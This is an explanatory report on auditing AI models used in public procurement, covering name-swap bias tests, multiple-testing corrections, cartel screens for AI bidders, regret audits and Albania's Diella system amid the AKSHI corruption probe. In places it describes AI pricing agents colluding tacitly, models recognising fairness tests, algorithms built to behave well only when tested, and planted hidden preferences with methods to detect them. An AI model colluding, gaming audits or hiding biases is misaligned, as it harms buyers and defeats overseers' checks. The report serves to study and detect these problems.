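The officer's files matter far more here than a similar set with just as many wins for A, perhaps because they include most of the cases in which A won with the worse offer. This result would strengthen the case against the officer but would not prove corruption, because the officer may have handled the contracts for which A was best suited. Training also involves some randomness, so the city should train each version several times before interpreting a difference of a few points.

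No published study appears to have tried this on purchasing records. The closest evidence comes from Song and colleagues, who found that balanced training data almost eliminated a preference for Amazon. However, they trained on new examples and did not remove old ones.

If the preference remains after the removal, the officer may be innocent, or the auditor may have missed some of the relevant files. Even a few missed files could matter, because a little training can be enough to create a bias. Tripathy and Buckmann adjusted only 5,888 of Gemma 3's 12 billion parameters, using 500 pairs of applications, and made it reject applicants with Black names far more often. They trained it deliberately to do this, so while their result shows that a bias can be added easily, it doesn't measure how often one would arise from ordinary records.

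### Step four: check the documents the model drafts

If a purchasing rule is written to suit one supplier, applying it fairly still produces favouritism. A test that swaps the suppliers' names on the offers will miss this, as it would have in the Chinese fertiliser tender.

The auditor gives the fine-tuned model and the base model the same 200 short purchase requests and asks each model to draft the requirements and scoring rules. Purchasing experts then mark any rule that looks needless or tailored to a particular supplier, without knowing which model wrote which draft. The auditor needs the base model's drafts for comparison because such rules are common in real tenders, as Chen's survey found.

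McNemar's test works here too. If the experts object to only the fine-tuned model's draft for 45 requests and to only the base model's draft for 15, the statistic is (45 − 15)² ÷ 60 = 15. A value at least that large would occur by chance in about one in 10,000 audits.

The auditor should also count how many local suppliers could meet each set of requirements. Requiring a needless certificate does little harm if all twelve local firms hold it, but it could decide the tender if only two do. If A is among the eligible firms unusually often, the drafts may favour A in particular.

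Auditors can also swap the firm names in the requests. One version might say that firm A supplied the city's current equipment, and another might name firm B and its products instead. A model that writes requirements to suit whichever firm is named favours incumbents in general, while one that does so only for A favours that firm in particular.

### Testing many suppliers at once

The city had a reason to suspect firm A before the audit began. If it instead tests all 50 regular suppliers at the 5% level, two or three will appear favoured or disfavoured even if the model is perfectly fair. Fifty firms also form 1,225 possible pairs, so the auditor would test each firm against a selection of the others and combine the results with a Bradley–Terry rating.

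Two standard corrections deal with the false alarms. Both rank the suppliers by p-value, starting with the smallest, and compare each with a limit. Holm's method divides 0.05 by the number of suppliers not yet ranked, so the limits are 0.05 ÷ 50, 0.05 ÷ 49 and so on. The Benjamini–Hochberg method multiplies 0.05 ÷ 50 by the supplier's rank. In this example, the other 46 suppliers all have p-values above 0.05:

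| Supplier | p-value | Holm limit | Benjamini–Hochberg limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.00001 | 0.00100 | 0.001 |
| C | 0.0009 | 0.00102 | 0.002 |
| D | 0.0015 | 0.00104 | 0.003 |
| E | 0.0030 | 0.00106 | 0.004 |

Holm's method stops at the first p-value above its limit, so it flags only A and C. Benjamini–Hochberg finds the largest p-value within its limit and flags everything up to it, including D and E.

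Holm's method keeps the chance of even one false flag below 5%. It still works when the tests depend on one another, as they do here because when one firm wins a contract, the others lose it. The Benjamini–Hochberg method is designed to keep false flags to about 5% of all flags on average. The city might use Benjamini–Hochberg to decide which suppliers to investigate, and Holm's method before making a public accusation.

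*Characterizing and Defending Utility-Hijacking in Instruction-Tuning Data Selection* (2026) applies both corrections to the related problem of a developer checking whether its software selects one supplier's training data suspiciously often. When the researchers reshuffled the data so that no supplier had a real advantage, Holm's method wrongly flagged at least one supplier in 2.9–5.1% of simulations, close to the intended limit.

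### How the design of an audit affects its verdict

Audits of the same models have reached opposite conclusions, perhaps partly because their questions were framed differently. *FairFund-Bench* (Lukk, 2026) gave 14 models requests for financial help under names that signalled the claimant's race. The models favoured minority claimants when rating one request at a time, but penalised some groups when ranking several side by side. When the models divided $10,000 among claimants, the racial gap was $121 if the requests also differed in other ways and $36 if they were otherwise identical.

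Vohra and Ravikiran (2026), in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, looked for the same reversal in hiring, lending and medical triage. They sent 40,726 requests to five models and did not find it. None of their 36 planned demographic comparisons was significant after correction for multiple testing. The order of the candidates seemed to matter at least as much as their names. Being listed first gave an advantage of 0.094 standard deviations, compared with 0.049 for the largest demographic effect on rankings, though the difference could be due to chance.

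Vohra and Ravikiran planted disparities of known size in the triage rankings to find out how small an effect they could detect. They measured a planted disparity of 0.50 standard deviations as 0.48, but could not distinguish one of 0.10 from zero. The city's auditor could do something similar by changing the recorded choice to firm A in a random 5% of pairs. This would check only the statistics. To check the whole audit, the city could fine-tune a copy of the model on rigged awards and see whether the name-swap test detects the favouritism.

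Vohra and Ravikiran also asked the models what the requests were for. When the applications were identical apart from the names, the models labelled the exercise a fairness test in 89% of open-ended answers and 100% of multiple-choice answers. They ranked the candidates equally in every such case. They also gave equal rankings to candidates who differed only in a hobby or neighbourhood, so the ties are not evidence of a hidden racial preference.

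When the applications varied and the models answered in their own words, they described only 2% of the requests as fairness tests. When they chose from a list, they picked that answer 70% of the time, but they picked it just as often for applications with no demographic difference, so choosing from a list probably prompted the answer. This is a good reason for the city to use pairs of realistic, different offers.

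If the offers in a pair differ, the favoured name may be on the better one more often. In one of Vohra and Ravikiran's additional checks, Black names appeared to lose 0.32 points on a five-point scale. Those names had been on weaker applications, and the gap fell to 0.01 once the researchers corrected for this. Swapping the names within every pair, as the city does, prevents this error.

The test should also use the same question that the city will use in its software. Mozo Quesada and colleagues found that swapping the order of two options changed between 0% and 73% of answers, depending on the model and topic, while rerunning the same questions changed about 0.5%. They also asked whether the first of two sentences was the more stereotypical one, and one model answered yes almost every time. That model would have scored 100% in an audit that always put the stereotypical sentence first, and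 0.5% in one that always put it second. A model asked "Is offer 1 better than offer 2?" could have the same problem.

Models may still favour some suppliers despite Vohra and Ravikiran's null results. Developers train their models to avoid racial bias, but probably give much less attention to whether the models favour well-known firms. In *Prestige over merit*, Howell, Wang and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4o-mini act as editor and reviewer for ten scientific papers under invented authors. The same papers got lower quality scores when the author worked at a less prestigious university. For the simulated editor, this held in every field after correction for multiple testing, but most of the effects on rejections were no longer significant. A supplier's reputation seems more like a university's prestige than like race, though the study used one fairly old model and only four universities.

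### Preferences that a name-swap test can miss

Swapping the names leaves other clues in place, such as product codes. A model that uses these clues to identify and favour firm A's offers will appear to be judging the content. The auditor can check for this using real offers from A and B that experts consider equally good. Each firm's offers should win about half the time, whatever name is on them.

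Barach (2026), in *Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring*, tests individual decisions by swapping several personal characteristics at once. On census data that stood in for job applications, the 5% of decisions that the method ranked highest included 55% of the people whom the characteristics had harmed. Barach defined harm by the same kind of swap, which makes this result weaker evidence for the method. The method also misses any clue that the auditor doesn't list, and correcting the flagged decisions did not equalise the groups, because supposedly neutral features such as education were related to group membership.

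A model that passes the test under one set of instructions may fail under another. Tripathy and Buckmann used a second model to search for instructions that would widen the racial gap in Gemma 3's approvals without mentioning race. One set it found told Gemma 3 to favour applicants with "social credibility", as reflected partly in their names. Gemma 3 then approved 37.6% of applicants with white names and 10.0% of those with Black names. Another set of instructions produced a gap of less than 2 percentage points. The city should repeat its audit whenever it changes the instructions, particularly if it adds something like "prefer trusted partners".

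They also measured the average difference in the model's internal activity between the white-name and Black-name applications, then added a multiple of this difference while the model reassessed 32 white-name applications it had approved. At some stages of processing, this turned nearly all the approvals into denials. Pushing the activity the other way had little effect. The information about race could influence decisions, but the researchers had to amplify the difference up to 40 times. The experiment therefore does not show that race affected the model's ordinary decisions.

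A model can also look fair because it rarely commits to an answer. Mozo Quesada and colleagues tested a commercial model, Jev, which answered "can't tell" or similar to 99.5% of ambiguous questions about social groups. Its bias score was close to zero, but the probabilities behind its answers leaned towards stereotypes. If the city's model usually refers close contests to an officer, the auditor should record the probability the model gives each firm as well as its final answers.

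All of these tests require the auditor to know what to look for. In *Distill to Detect*, Talaei, Chinta and colleagues (2026) tested whether an investigator could find a preference without knowing its subject. They trained a small Llama model to prefer the soft drink Fanta, stopping the training while the preference still appeared only when someone asked about drinks. An automated investigator that didn't know the subject found the preference in 33% of its sessions.

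The researchers then attached a small trainable add-on to the base model and trained it to imitate the suspect model's probabilities on 5,000 unrelated requests. The add-on was too small to copy every difference between the two models, so it mostly learned the strongest consistent difference. It began to mention Fanta in answers on other topics, and the investigator found the preference in every session. Detection of a planted preference for owls rose from 37% to 70%. The method worked less well on another model, Qwen3-4B, where the investigator found the two preferences in 47% and 40% of sessions.

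These preferences were simple, and the researchers think the method worked partly because they had planted them in a way that resembles the add-on. A model trained on ten years of tenders differs from its base model in many ways. The most consistent difference might be that it writes like a purchasing department, and the method might find that instead of a preference for A. Further training on maths problems did not stop the method from finding the owls, which is some evidence against this worry. But maths has little to do with owls, while a preference for A would be mixed up with everything else in the archive.

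*Diff Mining* (Kocher, West and colleagues, 2026) uses a simpler method. It runs the base model and the fine-tuned model on ordinary web text and lists the words whose scores fine-tuning most often raised. A model trained on false facts about baking, for example, gives "cake" a higher score even in unrelated text. For models with planted biases, the lists contained words related to about a third of the biases.

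If firm A's name appeared on such a list, the auditor could run a name-swap test on it. The name's appearance alone would not be evidence of favouritism, since it could be there only because it is common in the archive. Both methods also need the base model and the models' output probabilities, which many commercial services don't provide.

### When a supplier deserves its preference

The model may favour firm A because A delivers on time more often, a fact missing from the offers. *Characterizing and Defending Utility-Hijacking* acknowledges the same problem with its test, which can flag a supplier just for having good data.

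The auditor can test this explanation by stating in both offers that the bidder delivered on time in 45 of its last 50 contracts. If the net effect then falls from 10 points to 2, the model was mostly using A's name to guess at reliability. Song and colleagues saw something similar when they added missing prices to product listings. The city could then solve much of the problem by giving the model verified delivery records for every bidder and hiding the names. If the effect stays at 10 points, a guess about reliability is unlikely to be the reason.

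The city's delivery records can help to show whether A is more reliable, which is a separate question. Suppose A delivered on time in 90 of 100 contracts and its rivals in 80 of 100 similar ones. The difference is 10 percentage points, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0 to 20, so even 200 contracts leave a lot of doubt.

Auditors can also use the records to help estimate how large a preference would be justified. If a late delivery costs the city 10% of the contract's value on average, a supplier's being 10 percentage points less likely to deliver late is worth about 1% of the price, and even a 20-point advantage is worth only 2%. The model treated A's name as worth 4%. A's reliability would then justify only part of that preference, though advantages that the delivery records don't measure, such as better workmanship, could justify more.

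Delivery records can't show how the rejected bidders would have performed. They may also be misleading if the officer who favoured A recorded its late deliveries as punctual or gave it the easier jobs. Reports from the schools and depots that received the goods would be better evidence than the purchasing department's own files. Old records may be out of date, since a firm that was reliable eight years ago may have changed its staff or owners.

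Heavy favouritism makes it even harder to tell whether A deserved its preference, because it leaves rivals with fewer contracts to compare with A's. If A's rivals had won only 10 similar contracts and delivered 8 of them on time, the estimated difference would still be 10 points, but the interval would run from about −15 to 35.

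## Whether cartel screens work on AI bidders

Unlike favouritism by a purchasing model, collusion needs several bidders. Xinhua's *Singapore watchdog flags AI risks to competition, consumers* (2026) reports that Singapore's competition authority warned on 27 November 2026 that AI systems could learn to coordinate prices with competitors. The authority's chief executive, Alvin Koh, had said in May that there was little evidence of such coordination in Singapore so far. Galvez (2026), in *Singapore regulator says companies liable for AI antitrust harms*, also quotes Koh as saying that investigators won't find "a smoking gun between human actors". They would then have to rely more on the bids themselves, as cartel screens do.

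But researchers developed those screens on human cartels. The screens assume that honest estimators disagree about what a job will cost, that competing firms make their decisions separately, and that a cartel's chosen losers make sure they lose. Any of these assumptions may fail when models prepare the bids.

### Honest bids that look rigged

The coefficient of variation (CV) is used to flag tenders in which the bids are unusually close together. Honest bids usually spread out, partly because firms' costs differ and partly because their estimators read the same drawings differently. One estimator might expect 400 hours of digging and another 470. If the firms all used the same model, most of the variation in how they read the drawings could disappear.

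Suppose three firms pay similar prices for labour and materials. Each used to have its own estimator, but now each gives the drawings to the same model, without knowing that the others do.

| | Bids (millions) | CV | Relative distance (RD) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own estimators | 1.00, 1.05, 1.16 | 7.6% | 0.64 |
| Same model | 1.000, 1.007, 1.009 | 0.5% | 4.9 |

The new bids are within 1% of one another. The Swiss rule described earlier, which flags a tender if its CV is below 6% and its RD is above 1, would flag this one even though nobody colluded.

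The high RD is partly due to chance, which often produces an RD above 1 when there are three bidders. In that case, the RD depends only on the two gaps between the bids. If the bids are drawn uniformly at random from some range, the RD will be above 1 about 59% of the time, however wide the range is. So in honest tenders with three bidders, the CV is the main safeguard against false alarms. Once a shared model makes every CV tiny, the rule would flag more than half of these firms' tenders. Tenders with few bidders are common. Three bidders took part in 61% of the Chinese tenders that Chen studied. In *Anti-competition cases may rise with stricter enforcement, economic pressure and new tech*, Tan (2026) quotes a lawyer who says that many purchases in Singapore require at least three bids.

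The shared model could also overestimate the digging. All three bids would then be too high, which would cost the buyer money without any collusion.

### Whether different models make different mistakes

Shared software can harm the firms that use it even if it is more accurate than their own staff. *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) shows this with a model in which two firms take turns, in random order, hiring one person each from the same pool. Each firm can rank the candidates itself or use a common algorithm. If both use the algorithm, the second firm to choose gets the runner-up from a ranking that may be wrong, whereas its own ranking would have been independent of the first firm's. At some levels of accuracy, each firm does better with the algorithm whatever the other does, yet both would be better off if neither used it. *Price of Anarchy of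 Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) puts a limit on the total loss in a related hiring market and concludes that the risk to overall welfare doesn't seem grave.

Screens face a different problem because firms that use the same model will tend to make the same mistakes. Using different models may not help much. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong answers at random. Models from the same company agreed more often, but so did more accurate models, which suggests that the problem could grow as models improve. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time.

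A multiple-choice question can have one especially tempting wrong answer, so these results may not apply to cost estimates. Kim and colleagues also had 20 models rate how well résumés fitted job descriptions, a task more like estimating. For two models of average accuracy from different companies, the correlation between their errors was about 0.65. However, the researchers measured errors against their own ratings. If they rated a résumé oddly, both models would appear to make the same mistake, which would raise the correlation.

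*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026) reports an even higher correlation, 0.77, between the forecasting errors of models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, compared with 0.1–0.3 among human forecasters. The comparison probably overstates the difference. Spiro defines an error as the gap between the forecast and what happened, so two forecasters who gave every event a 50% chance would have perfectly correlated errors without sharing any misconception. The human figure also comes from a separate study.

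Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, tested whether combining models from different families reduces shared errors. They read 15 models' judgements of true and false claims from the models' internal activity. With one of their two methods, the correlation between errors was 0.36 for pairs from the same family and 0.26 for mixed pairs. But mixed pairs accepted the same false claim 8.9% of the time, compared with 9.8% for pairs from the same family. The improvement was small because about half of these shared errors would have happened by chance.

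None of these studies involved bids. On bidding, Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026) found in *Collusion with Competitive Marginals* that deployments of the same model can bid alike without any contact, and that tests of a single bidder's prices do not detect this. Nobody appears to have measured how closely different firms' models price the same real construction job.

Some statistical tests directly check whether firms' bids still move together after accounting for costs. Honest firms that use the same AI model could fail such a test. These tests can also miss a careful cartel. *Swimming in Dark Water* (2026) found that standard tests missed much of the Ticino cartel because its members ranked their bids in line with costs and set the cover bids accordingly.

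Different models can also keep prices high together. *Who Leads and Who Collects* (2026) found that using models from different vendors does not in itself reduce collusion. In Keppo and colleagues' simulations, however, pairing incompatible types of algorithms stopped it entirely.

### Losers that try to win

The RD detects the gap that a cartel leaves between its chosen winner and the cover bids. The agents that kept prices high in the simulated markets had no chosen winner. Each tried to maximise its own profit, and most sold something in every round. If bidding models behaved like this and all added a similar percentage to their bids, neither the RD nor the CV would change.

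A model could also learn to submit cover bids even when there is no cartel. Suppose one firm's model was trained on the files of a Ticino cartel member, where most bids were meant to lose. The model bids 1.35 million against honest rivals at 1.00 and 1.05 million. The CV is 16.7%, so the tender looks highly competitive. The main sign of a problem is that the firm rarely wins.

If all three firms had trained their models on such files, they might bid 1.33, 1.35 and 1.36 million. The CV would be 1.1% and the RD 2.8, so the rule would flag the tender. But the cartel behind these prices may have broken up twenty years ago, and an investigator who searched the firms' offices for a current agreement would find none.

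### Regret audits

An alternative is to ignore how close the bids are and check whether a firm keeps passing up profit, as economists did with the isolated winning bids in Japan. Hartline, Long and Zhang (2024), in *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion*, developed a test of this kind for pricing algorithms. It measures regret, the extra profit that a seller could have made by consistently replacing some of its prices with others:

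regret = (profit with the best replacements − actual profit) ÷ number of rounds

Each replacement must have the form "whenever you charged p, charge q instead". The calculation holds rivals' prices fixed, so fear of retaliation doesn't justify a high price.

Take a model that bids 1.10, 1.20 or 1.30 million for jobs that each cost its firm 1.00 million. It has bid 1.30 million in 50 tenders and 1.10 million in another 50. The lowest bid wins and the buyer publishes all the bids, so an auditor can work out what the firm would have won with each bid:

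| Tenders | Bidding 1.10 | Bidding 1.20 | Bidding 1.30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 where it bid 1.30 | 50 wins, 5.0 million profit | 45 wins, 9.0 million | **25 wins, 7.5 million** |
| 50 where it bid 1.10 | **40 wins, 4.0 million profit** | 10 wins, 2.0 million | no wins |

The figures in bold show what happened and add up to a profit of 11.5 million. If the model had bid 1.20 million whenever it bid 1.30, its profit would have been 13.0 million. The difference is 1.5 million over 100 tenders, so its regret is 15,000 per tender. An algorithm learning to maximise its own profit would reduce this regret towards zero over time.

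A simpler test would compare the actual profit with the profit from making the best single bid every time. The bidder here would pass, because the best such bid, 1.20 million, would have earned only 11.0 million. Hartline and colleagues give a similar example, in which a seller with private information about its customers colludes but passes this test.

The regret test allows bids to move together, since honest sellers also respond to the same changes in demand, so it is useful for checking the three firms that share a model. Suppose they always bid within 1% of one another, at about 1.00 million, and each wins a third of the tenders. If the job costs them 0.90 million, any one of them could cut its bid by 1%, win almost every time and earn about 2.7 times as much, so it would fail the test. If the job costs 0.99 million, the cut would leave no profit, and the firm would pass or come very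 close, even though the CV is the same in both cases.

A firm can fail a test for low regret without colluding, perhaps because its model adds 10% to every estimate. Hartline and colleagues accept this but argue that regulators could still require low regret, because sellers can use known algorithms that achieve it.

That may be reasonable for an online shop, but the audit can need a huge amount of data. In most markets, nobody sees what would have happened at a different price, so the algorithm has to try every price occasionally, and the auditor gives more weight to results from rarely tried prices. With three possible prices, each used at least 10% of the time, the researchers' formula requires about 1.3 million rounds to reduce the margin of error to 10% of the highest price. The formula is cautious, and published bids would greatly reduce the number, but a construction firm might bid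 for only 30 jobs a year.

*Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion, Refined* (Hartline, Wang and Zhang, 2025) removes the requirement that a seller try every price. For any price the seller never used, the test assumes the worst outcome consistent with the data, and the seller passes if its regret would still be low. This lets more non-collusive algorithms pass.

Unknown costs remain a weakness in both versions. The auditor has only a range of plausible costs and uses the one most favourable to the seller. If the auditor in the example accepted that each job cost 1.07 million, the regret would fall from 15,000 to 2,000 per tender. In simulations by Hartline and colleagues, algorithms that charged too much passed the 2025 audit once the auditor allowed a wide enough range of costs. A model that has learned inflated costs from a cartel member's padded estimates could cause the same problem without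 any intent to cheat.

*Algorithmic Collusion is Algorithm Orchestration* (2025) proposes another test. An auditor simulates the prices that the same kind of algorithms would charge if each firm had chosen its algorithm's settings in its own interest, then checks whether the actual prices follow the same distribution.

### Testing suspicious markets by experiment

Screens may be more useful for deciding where to run an experiment than for reaching a verdict. Seredyński and Tsaousoglou (2026) used them this way in *AI agents in Algorithmic Electricity Markets*. They simulated a small electricity grid with four generators, each controlled by an algorithm that learned to bid by trial and error. The 18 versions of the market differed in the level of demand, how much the generators' costs differed, and whether power lines could become congested. The algorithms learned over 100,000 rounds in each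 version.

The researchers compared prices and profits with what they would have been if every generator had bid its true cost. They also measured how stable prices were, whether bids moved together and how much a generator could gain immediately by bidding differently. They then chose three markets where prices were fairly stable and at least one generator was passing up a short-term gain, and ran three experiments on each.

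| Experiment | Two markets with low demand | Market with medium demand |
|---|---|---|
| Force one generator to pursue short-term profit | Rivals cut their bids, then gradually raised them again | No clear reaction |
| Retrain the algorithms with little memory or foresight, then force the change again | Rivals no longer reacted | No clear reaction |
| Let the generators take turns choosing their most profitable bid | Early gains, then mostly lower profits than before | No such pattern |

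Seredyński and Tsaousoglou conclude that the two low-demand markets are consistent with tacit collusion, meaning coordination without an agreement. They think prices in the third market were high because congested lines left buyers with few alternatives. A screen based on prices alone could not have distinguished between these two explanations.

The evidence for collusion is weaker than it looks in the table. The researchers expected retraining to lower the bids, but it didn't do so consistently. They still counted the result as evidence of collusion because the punishment disappeared. They also accept that congestion probably explains part of the high prices in these markets too. During training, the algorithms could use information about the whole market that real competitors wouldn't share. The experiments covered only three of the 18 markets, so nobody knows how many collusive markets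 the screens missed.

Still, an auditor can give a bidding model the same job twice, changing only the rival's previous bid. This is an advantage over auditing firms, because nobody can find out what a Ticino firm would have bid in 2002 if a rival had undercut it the week before. Honest firms follow price cuts too, so a lower bid isn't enough to show collusion. A temporary cut deep enough to sacrifice profit, followed by a return to high prices, would be much more suspicious.

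For simple pricing algorithms, an auditor can go further and map every response. Eschenbaum and Meylahn (2026), in *Auditing Algorithmic Collusion from Strategy Graphs*, query frozen copies of the competitors' algorithms and trace how each combination of prices leads to the next. Some features of the map were strongly correlated with profits above the competitive level. A language model that reads tender documents can receive far too many inputs to map completely, so an auditor would have to choose which input changes to test.

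The auditor could also rerun the bids of the three firms that share a model, with all information about rivals removed. If the new bids are still within 1% of one another, the firms' models can't be reacting to rivals' latest moves, and a shared estimate becomes the more likely explanation. The models might still have learned the same mark-up from old cartel files, so the auditor should run the base model on the same jobs as well.

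Hartline and colleagues are sceptical of testing algorithms on simulated inputs because an algorithm may meet very different situations in real use, and because a firm could design it to behave well only during tests, as Volkswagen did with its cars' emissions. Rerunning real tenders with a single detail changed would bring the tests closer to real use. To detect an algorithm designed to behave well only during tests, the auditor would need to compare the test results with the bids the firm actually submitted.

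### Tests for a buyer's model

The CV, the RD and regret audits examine bids, so they are little help in detecting a buyer's model that favours firm A. Tests based on awards are more useful. For example, the check for incumbents that win too many near-ties assumes only that either bidder should be about equally likely to win a very close contest, which should hold whether a model or a purchasing officer chooses the winner.

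The test may work better on a model. Near-ties can be scarce in real tenders, but an auditor can create as many as needed by adjusting pairs of offers until independent experts rate them equally. In 1,600 such pairs, incumbents would win about 800 by chance, with a standard deviation of 20, so 864 wins (54%) would be hard to attribute to chance. The auditor shouldn't use the model's own scores to decide which offers are nearly tied, because the model may already have raised the incumbent's score. Stating the cost of changing supplier in every pair would also help, since that cost is a legitimate reason to stay with the incumbent.

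Unlike a name-swap test on firm A, this can reveal a general preference for incumbents. In the Philippines, Villamil and Kertész looked for pairs of firms in which one kept losing to the other. Auditors could do the same using the model's awards instead of the officials'.

### Screening the archive or the output

A developer could run the usual screens on an archive and delete the suspicious tenders before training. The evidence that screens work is stronger for an archive than for a model's bids, because people made the archived bids and researchers have tested the screens on confirmed human cartels. But the screens may not be accurate enough to clean an archive, even if they are accurate enough to justify starting an investigation.

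Suppose an archive consists of the 1,000 tenders in the earlier example, 50 of them rigged. The table shows what would be left after filtering the archive with either the lasso, at its error rates on Swiss tenders, or the network-based detector, at its error rates on Ohio's school milk tenders.

| | Honest tenders | Rigged tenders | Share rigged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original archive | 950 | 50 | 5.0% |
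| Filtered, Swiss error rates | 779 | 7 | 0.9% |
| Filtered, Ohio error rates | 694 | 39 | 5.3% |

With the Swiss error rates, filtering removes most of the rigged tenders but also 171 honest ones. With the Ohio rates, it removes 256 honest tenders, and the share of rigged tenders among those left is slightly higher than before. The developer usually can't tell which rates apply. Imhof and colleagues found that collusion shifted the screens in the same direction in 12 of 13 markets, but the screens' normal levels and the size of the shift varied, even within one country.

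The honest tenders that a filter removes are mostly those with close bids, such as routine jobs, so a model trained on the rest would have fewer examples of ordinary work.

Filtering out rigged bids can also leave a cartel's effects in other records. In Ticino, for example, the inflated engineers' estimates would remain in the buyers' files. Filtering also doesn't change what the general model learned before it was trained on the archive.

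Tests of the finished model cover all of these sources because they measure what the model does, whatever the cause. They also don't require the developer to know which old tenders were rigged. The case for testing a model's output is therefore stronger when deciding whether it is safe to use, provided that the auditor runs experiments and compares the model with its base model, rather than relying on the CV and the RD alone. So far, the evidence for those experiments comes from simulated markets, and no one appears to have tried them on a real firm's bidding model.

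Archive screening could still help explain why a model bids too high. The developer can retrain the model without the flagged tenders, using the same kind of control as for the suspect officer's files. If bids fall more than in the control, the flagged tenders probably contributed to the high bids, even if some of them were honest.

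## Albania's AI procurement minister and the agency that built it

Albania has made the best-known government attempt to bring AI into public tenders. Its system, Diella, began in January 2025 as a virtual assistant on e-Albania, the government's website for public services. According to *Ministra albanesa creada con IA para combatir la corrupción* (Pérez, 2026), the state's IT agency, the National Agency for the Information Society (AKSHI), created Diella with technology from Microsoft and OpenAI. Diella had helped issue 36,600 digital documents and provide nearly 1,000 services, according to official figures that Dawn (2025) published in September.

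In the same month, Prime Minister Edi Rama presented Diella as a minister and promised that "public tenders will be 100% incorruptible". The appointment had little legal substance. DW's *Edi Rama wants you to trust Diella, Albania's AI minister* (2025) reports that Albania's constitution allows only natural persons to be ministers, and that the decree approving the cabinet didn't list Diella but made Rama responsible for the "virtual minister".

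### What Diella has done in procurement

No published account appears to describe a tender that Diella scored or decided. In October 2025, DW found no evidence that it had a real decision-making role, and Besmir Semanaj, an Albanian IT expert, called it "just a chatbot". He had still seen no public evidence of a change when Shehu (2026) interviewed him again in February for *World's first virtual minister in court in Albania*. In August, IntelliNews still reported in *Agency behind Albania's AI minister faces corruption investigation* (2026) that Diella would eventually evaluate tenders.

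Koha's *Albania created “Diella” to fight corruption*, a summary of a New York Times article, mentions a more favourable analysis from December 2025, in which experts at the German Council on Foreign Relations concluded that the AI ministry had made tender decisions more efficient and impartial. It is hard to see which decisions they could have meant, because almost a year later Rama was still describing Diella's work on tenders as a plan.

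He did so on 17 November 2026, when the government presented a new centralised purchasing model. Under it, a specialised body called the Centralised Purchasing Operator will plan and run tenders for ministries. Diella introduced the model in a video message, according to 24 Orë's *Ministrja Diella prezanton modelin e ri të Prokurimeve të Përqendruara* (2026).

In his speech in the Media and Information Agency's *Modeli i ri i Prokurimit të Përqendruar*, Rama said the government was ready to start building a new electronic procurement system. Diella would keep a virtual file on every business, drawing on more than 40 public registers, so that bidders no longer had to collect paperwork. It would also oversee the drafting of technical specifications, the calculation of maximum budgets and the evaluation of offers. Rama said Diella was being prepared for this work. In its introduction to the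 speech, the agency adds that people will still make the decisions.

There is no firm start date for using AI in procurement. The Media and Information Agency's undated notice, *Inteligjenca artificiale në prokurimet publike*, reports that the economy minister, Delina Ibrahimaj, aims to introduce it by the autumn of the following year. VloraNews' *Rama zgjeron “ekipin” virtual/ Pas Diellës, së shpejti shfaqet edhe Gjoni* reports that Rama has also announced a second avatar, Gjoni, to work on procurement.

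If the government carries out this plan, Diella will help draft requirements and compare offers, so an audit would have to cover both tasks.

### The investigation of AKSHI

On 16 December 2025, Albania's special anti-corruption prosecutors (SPAK) carried out an operation against an alleged criminal group inside and around AKSHI. The operation led to restrictions on eight people, according to the Tirana Times' *AKSHI Director Arrested in Major Corruption Probe* (2025). A special court placed AKSHI's director, Mirlinda Karçanaj, and her deputy under house arrest.

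Prosecutors allege that the group, led by two businessmen, chose the winners of AKSHI's tenders in advance and inflated the contracts' value, with the help of senior officials. The Tirana Times' *Arrest Exposes Albania's Crime-Politics Nexus* (2026) reports that the investigation covers 19 procurement procedures with a combined ceiling of about €59 million. Prosecutors also allege that officials took kickbacks, including cash hidden in wine boxes. They accuse three other businessmen of helping the scheme through fictitious invoices and sham participation in tenders, which would mean that some of the losing offers were cover bids.

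The alleged methods included violence. Prosecutors say the group threatened competitors to make them withdraw their appeals. They suspect that a technology entrepreneur who had challenged more than a dozen AKSHI tenders was kidnapped and received death threats in 2025.

So far, the reported court rulings concern only interim measures. A first-instance court approved the seizure of assets worth more than €40 million, but an appeals court overturned part of what the prosecutors had requested. The High Court ended Karçanaj's house arrest after her lawyers appealed. She must now report to the judicial police twice a month and may not leave the country, according to Gazeta Shqip's *Ish-drejtoresha e AKSHI-t, Mirlinda Karçanaj paraqitet në SPAK*. Top Channel's *Ish-drejtoresha e AKSH-it sërish në SPAK* (2026) records that she reported on 17 November, the day of the purchasing presentation.

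Accounts of the case use the word "charged" loosely. In early 2026, Koha reported that the two officials had not yet been formally charged. By August, IntelliNews reported charges against both of them and two owners of technology companies, but no indictments. In November, Gazeta Shqip still described Karçanaj as under investigation. No court is known to have found that anyone rigged an AKSHI tender.

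The government has said little about the case. The Prime Minister's Office didn't respond to the Tirana Times in December 2025, and Rama later said "we have to wait and see". According to Alfapress's repost of a *New York Times* article, Dr Hoxhaj, an expert the newspaper interviewed, said the government had not interfered in the investigation.

In his November speech, Rama defended Albanian procurement as a whole. He argued that a flawed tender makes the news while the many sound ones don't, just as a hospital's failed operation gets more attention than its successful ones. He also said that 23% of Albanian contracts had only one bid in 2025, compared with 32.3% in the EU. That comparison is poor evidence against these allegations, which include sham participation in tenders.

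Rama also rejected the complaint that only a handful of people have access to public money, pointing out that small and medium-sized firms win 93% of contracts. But a favoured firm can be small, so this figure doesn't show how widely the contracts are shared.

### Control of the records and the model

The allegations concern people and contracts. No published source appears to claim that anyone trained Diella on rigged tenders or that it favours a supplier. IntelliNews reports that Diella's development was not among the suspect tenders.

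It isn't clear whether Diella has a model of its own. When DW looked into it in 2025, the government had released no details of Diella's training data, code or human supervision. A chatbot can run on a general-purpose model with written instructions and a set of documents to search. If Diella works this way, old tenders could influence its advice only through those documents or the general model's training data.

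If the government does train a model on past tenders, the effect of the suspect ones would depend on what else is in the archive. Nineteen rigged tenders would make up 0.4% of an archive of 5,000 from across the government, probably too few to create a general preference, but almost 10% of an archive of 200 IT tenders. (Both archive sizes are invented.) Appeals that bidders withdrew under threat would make the problem worse, because the files would show a dropped complaint and an award that stood.

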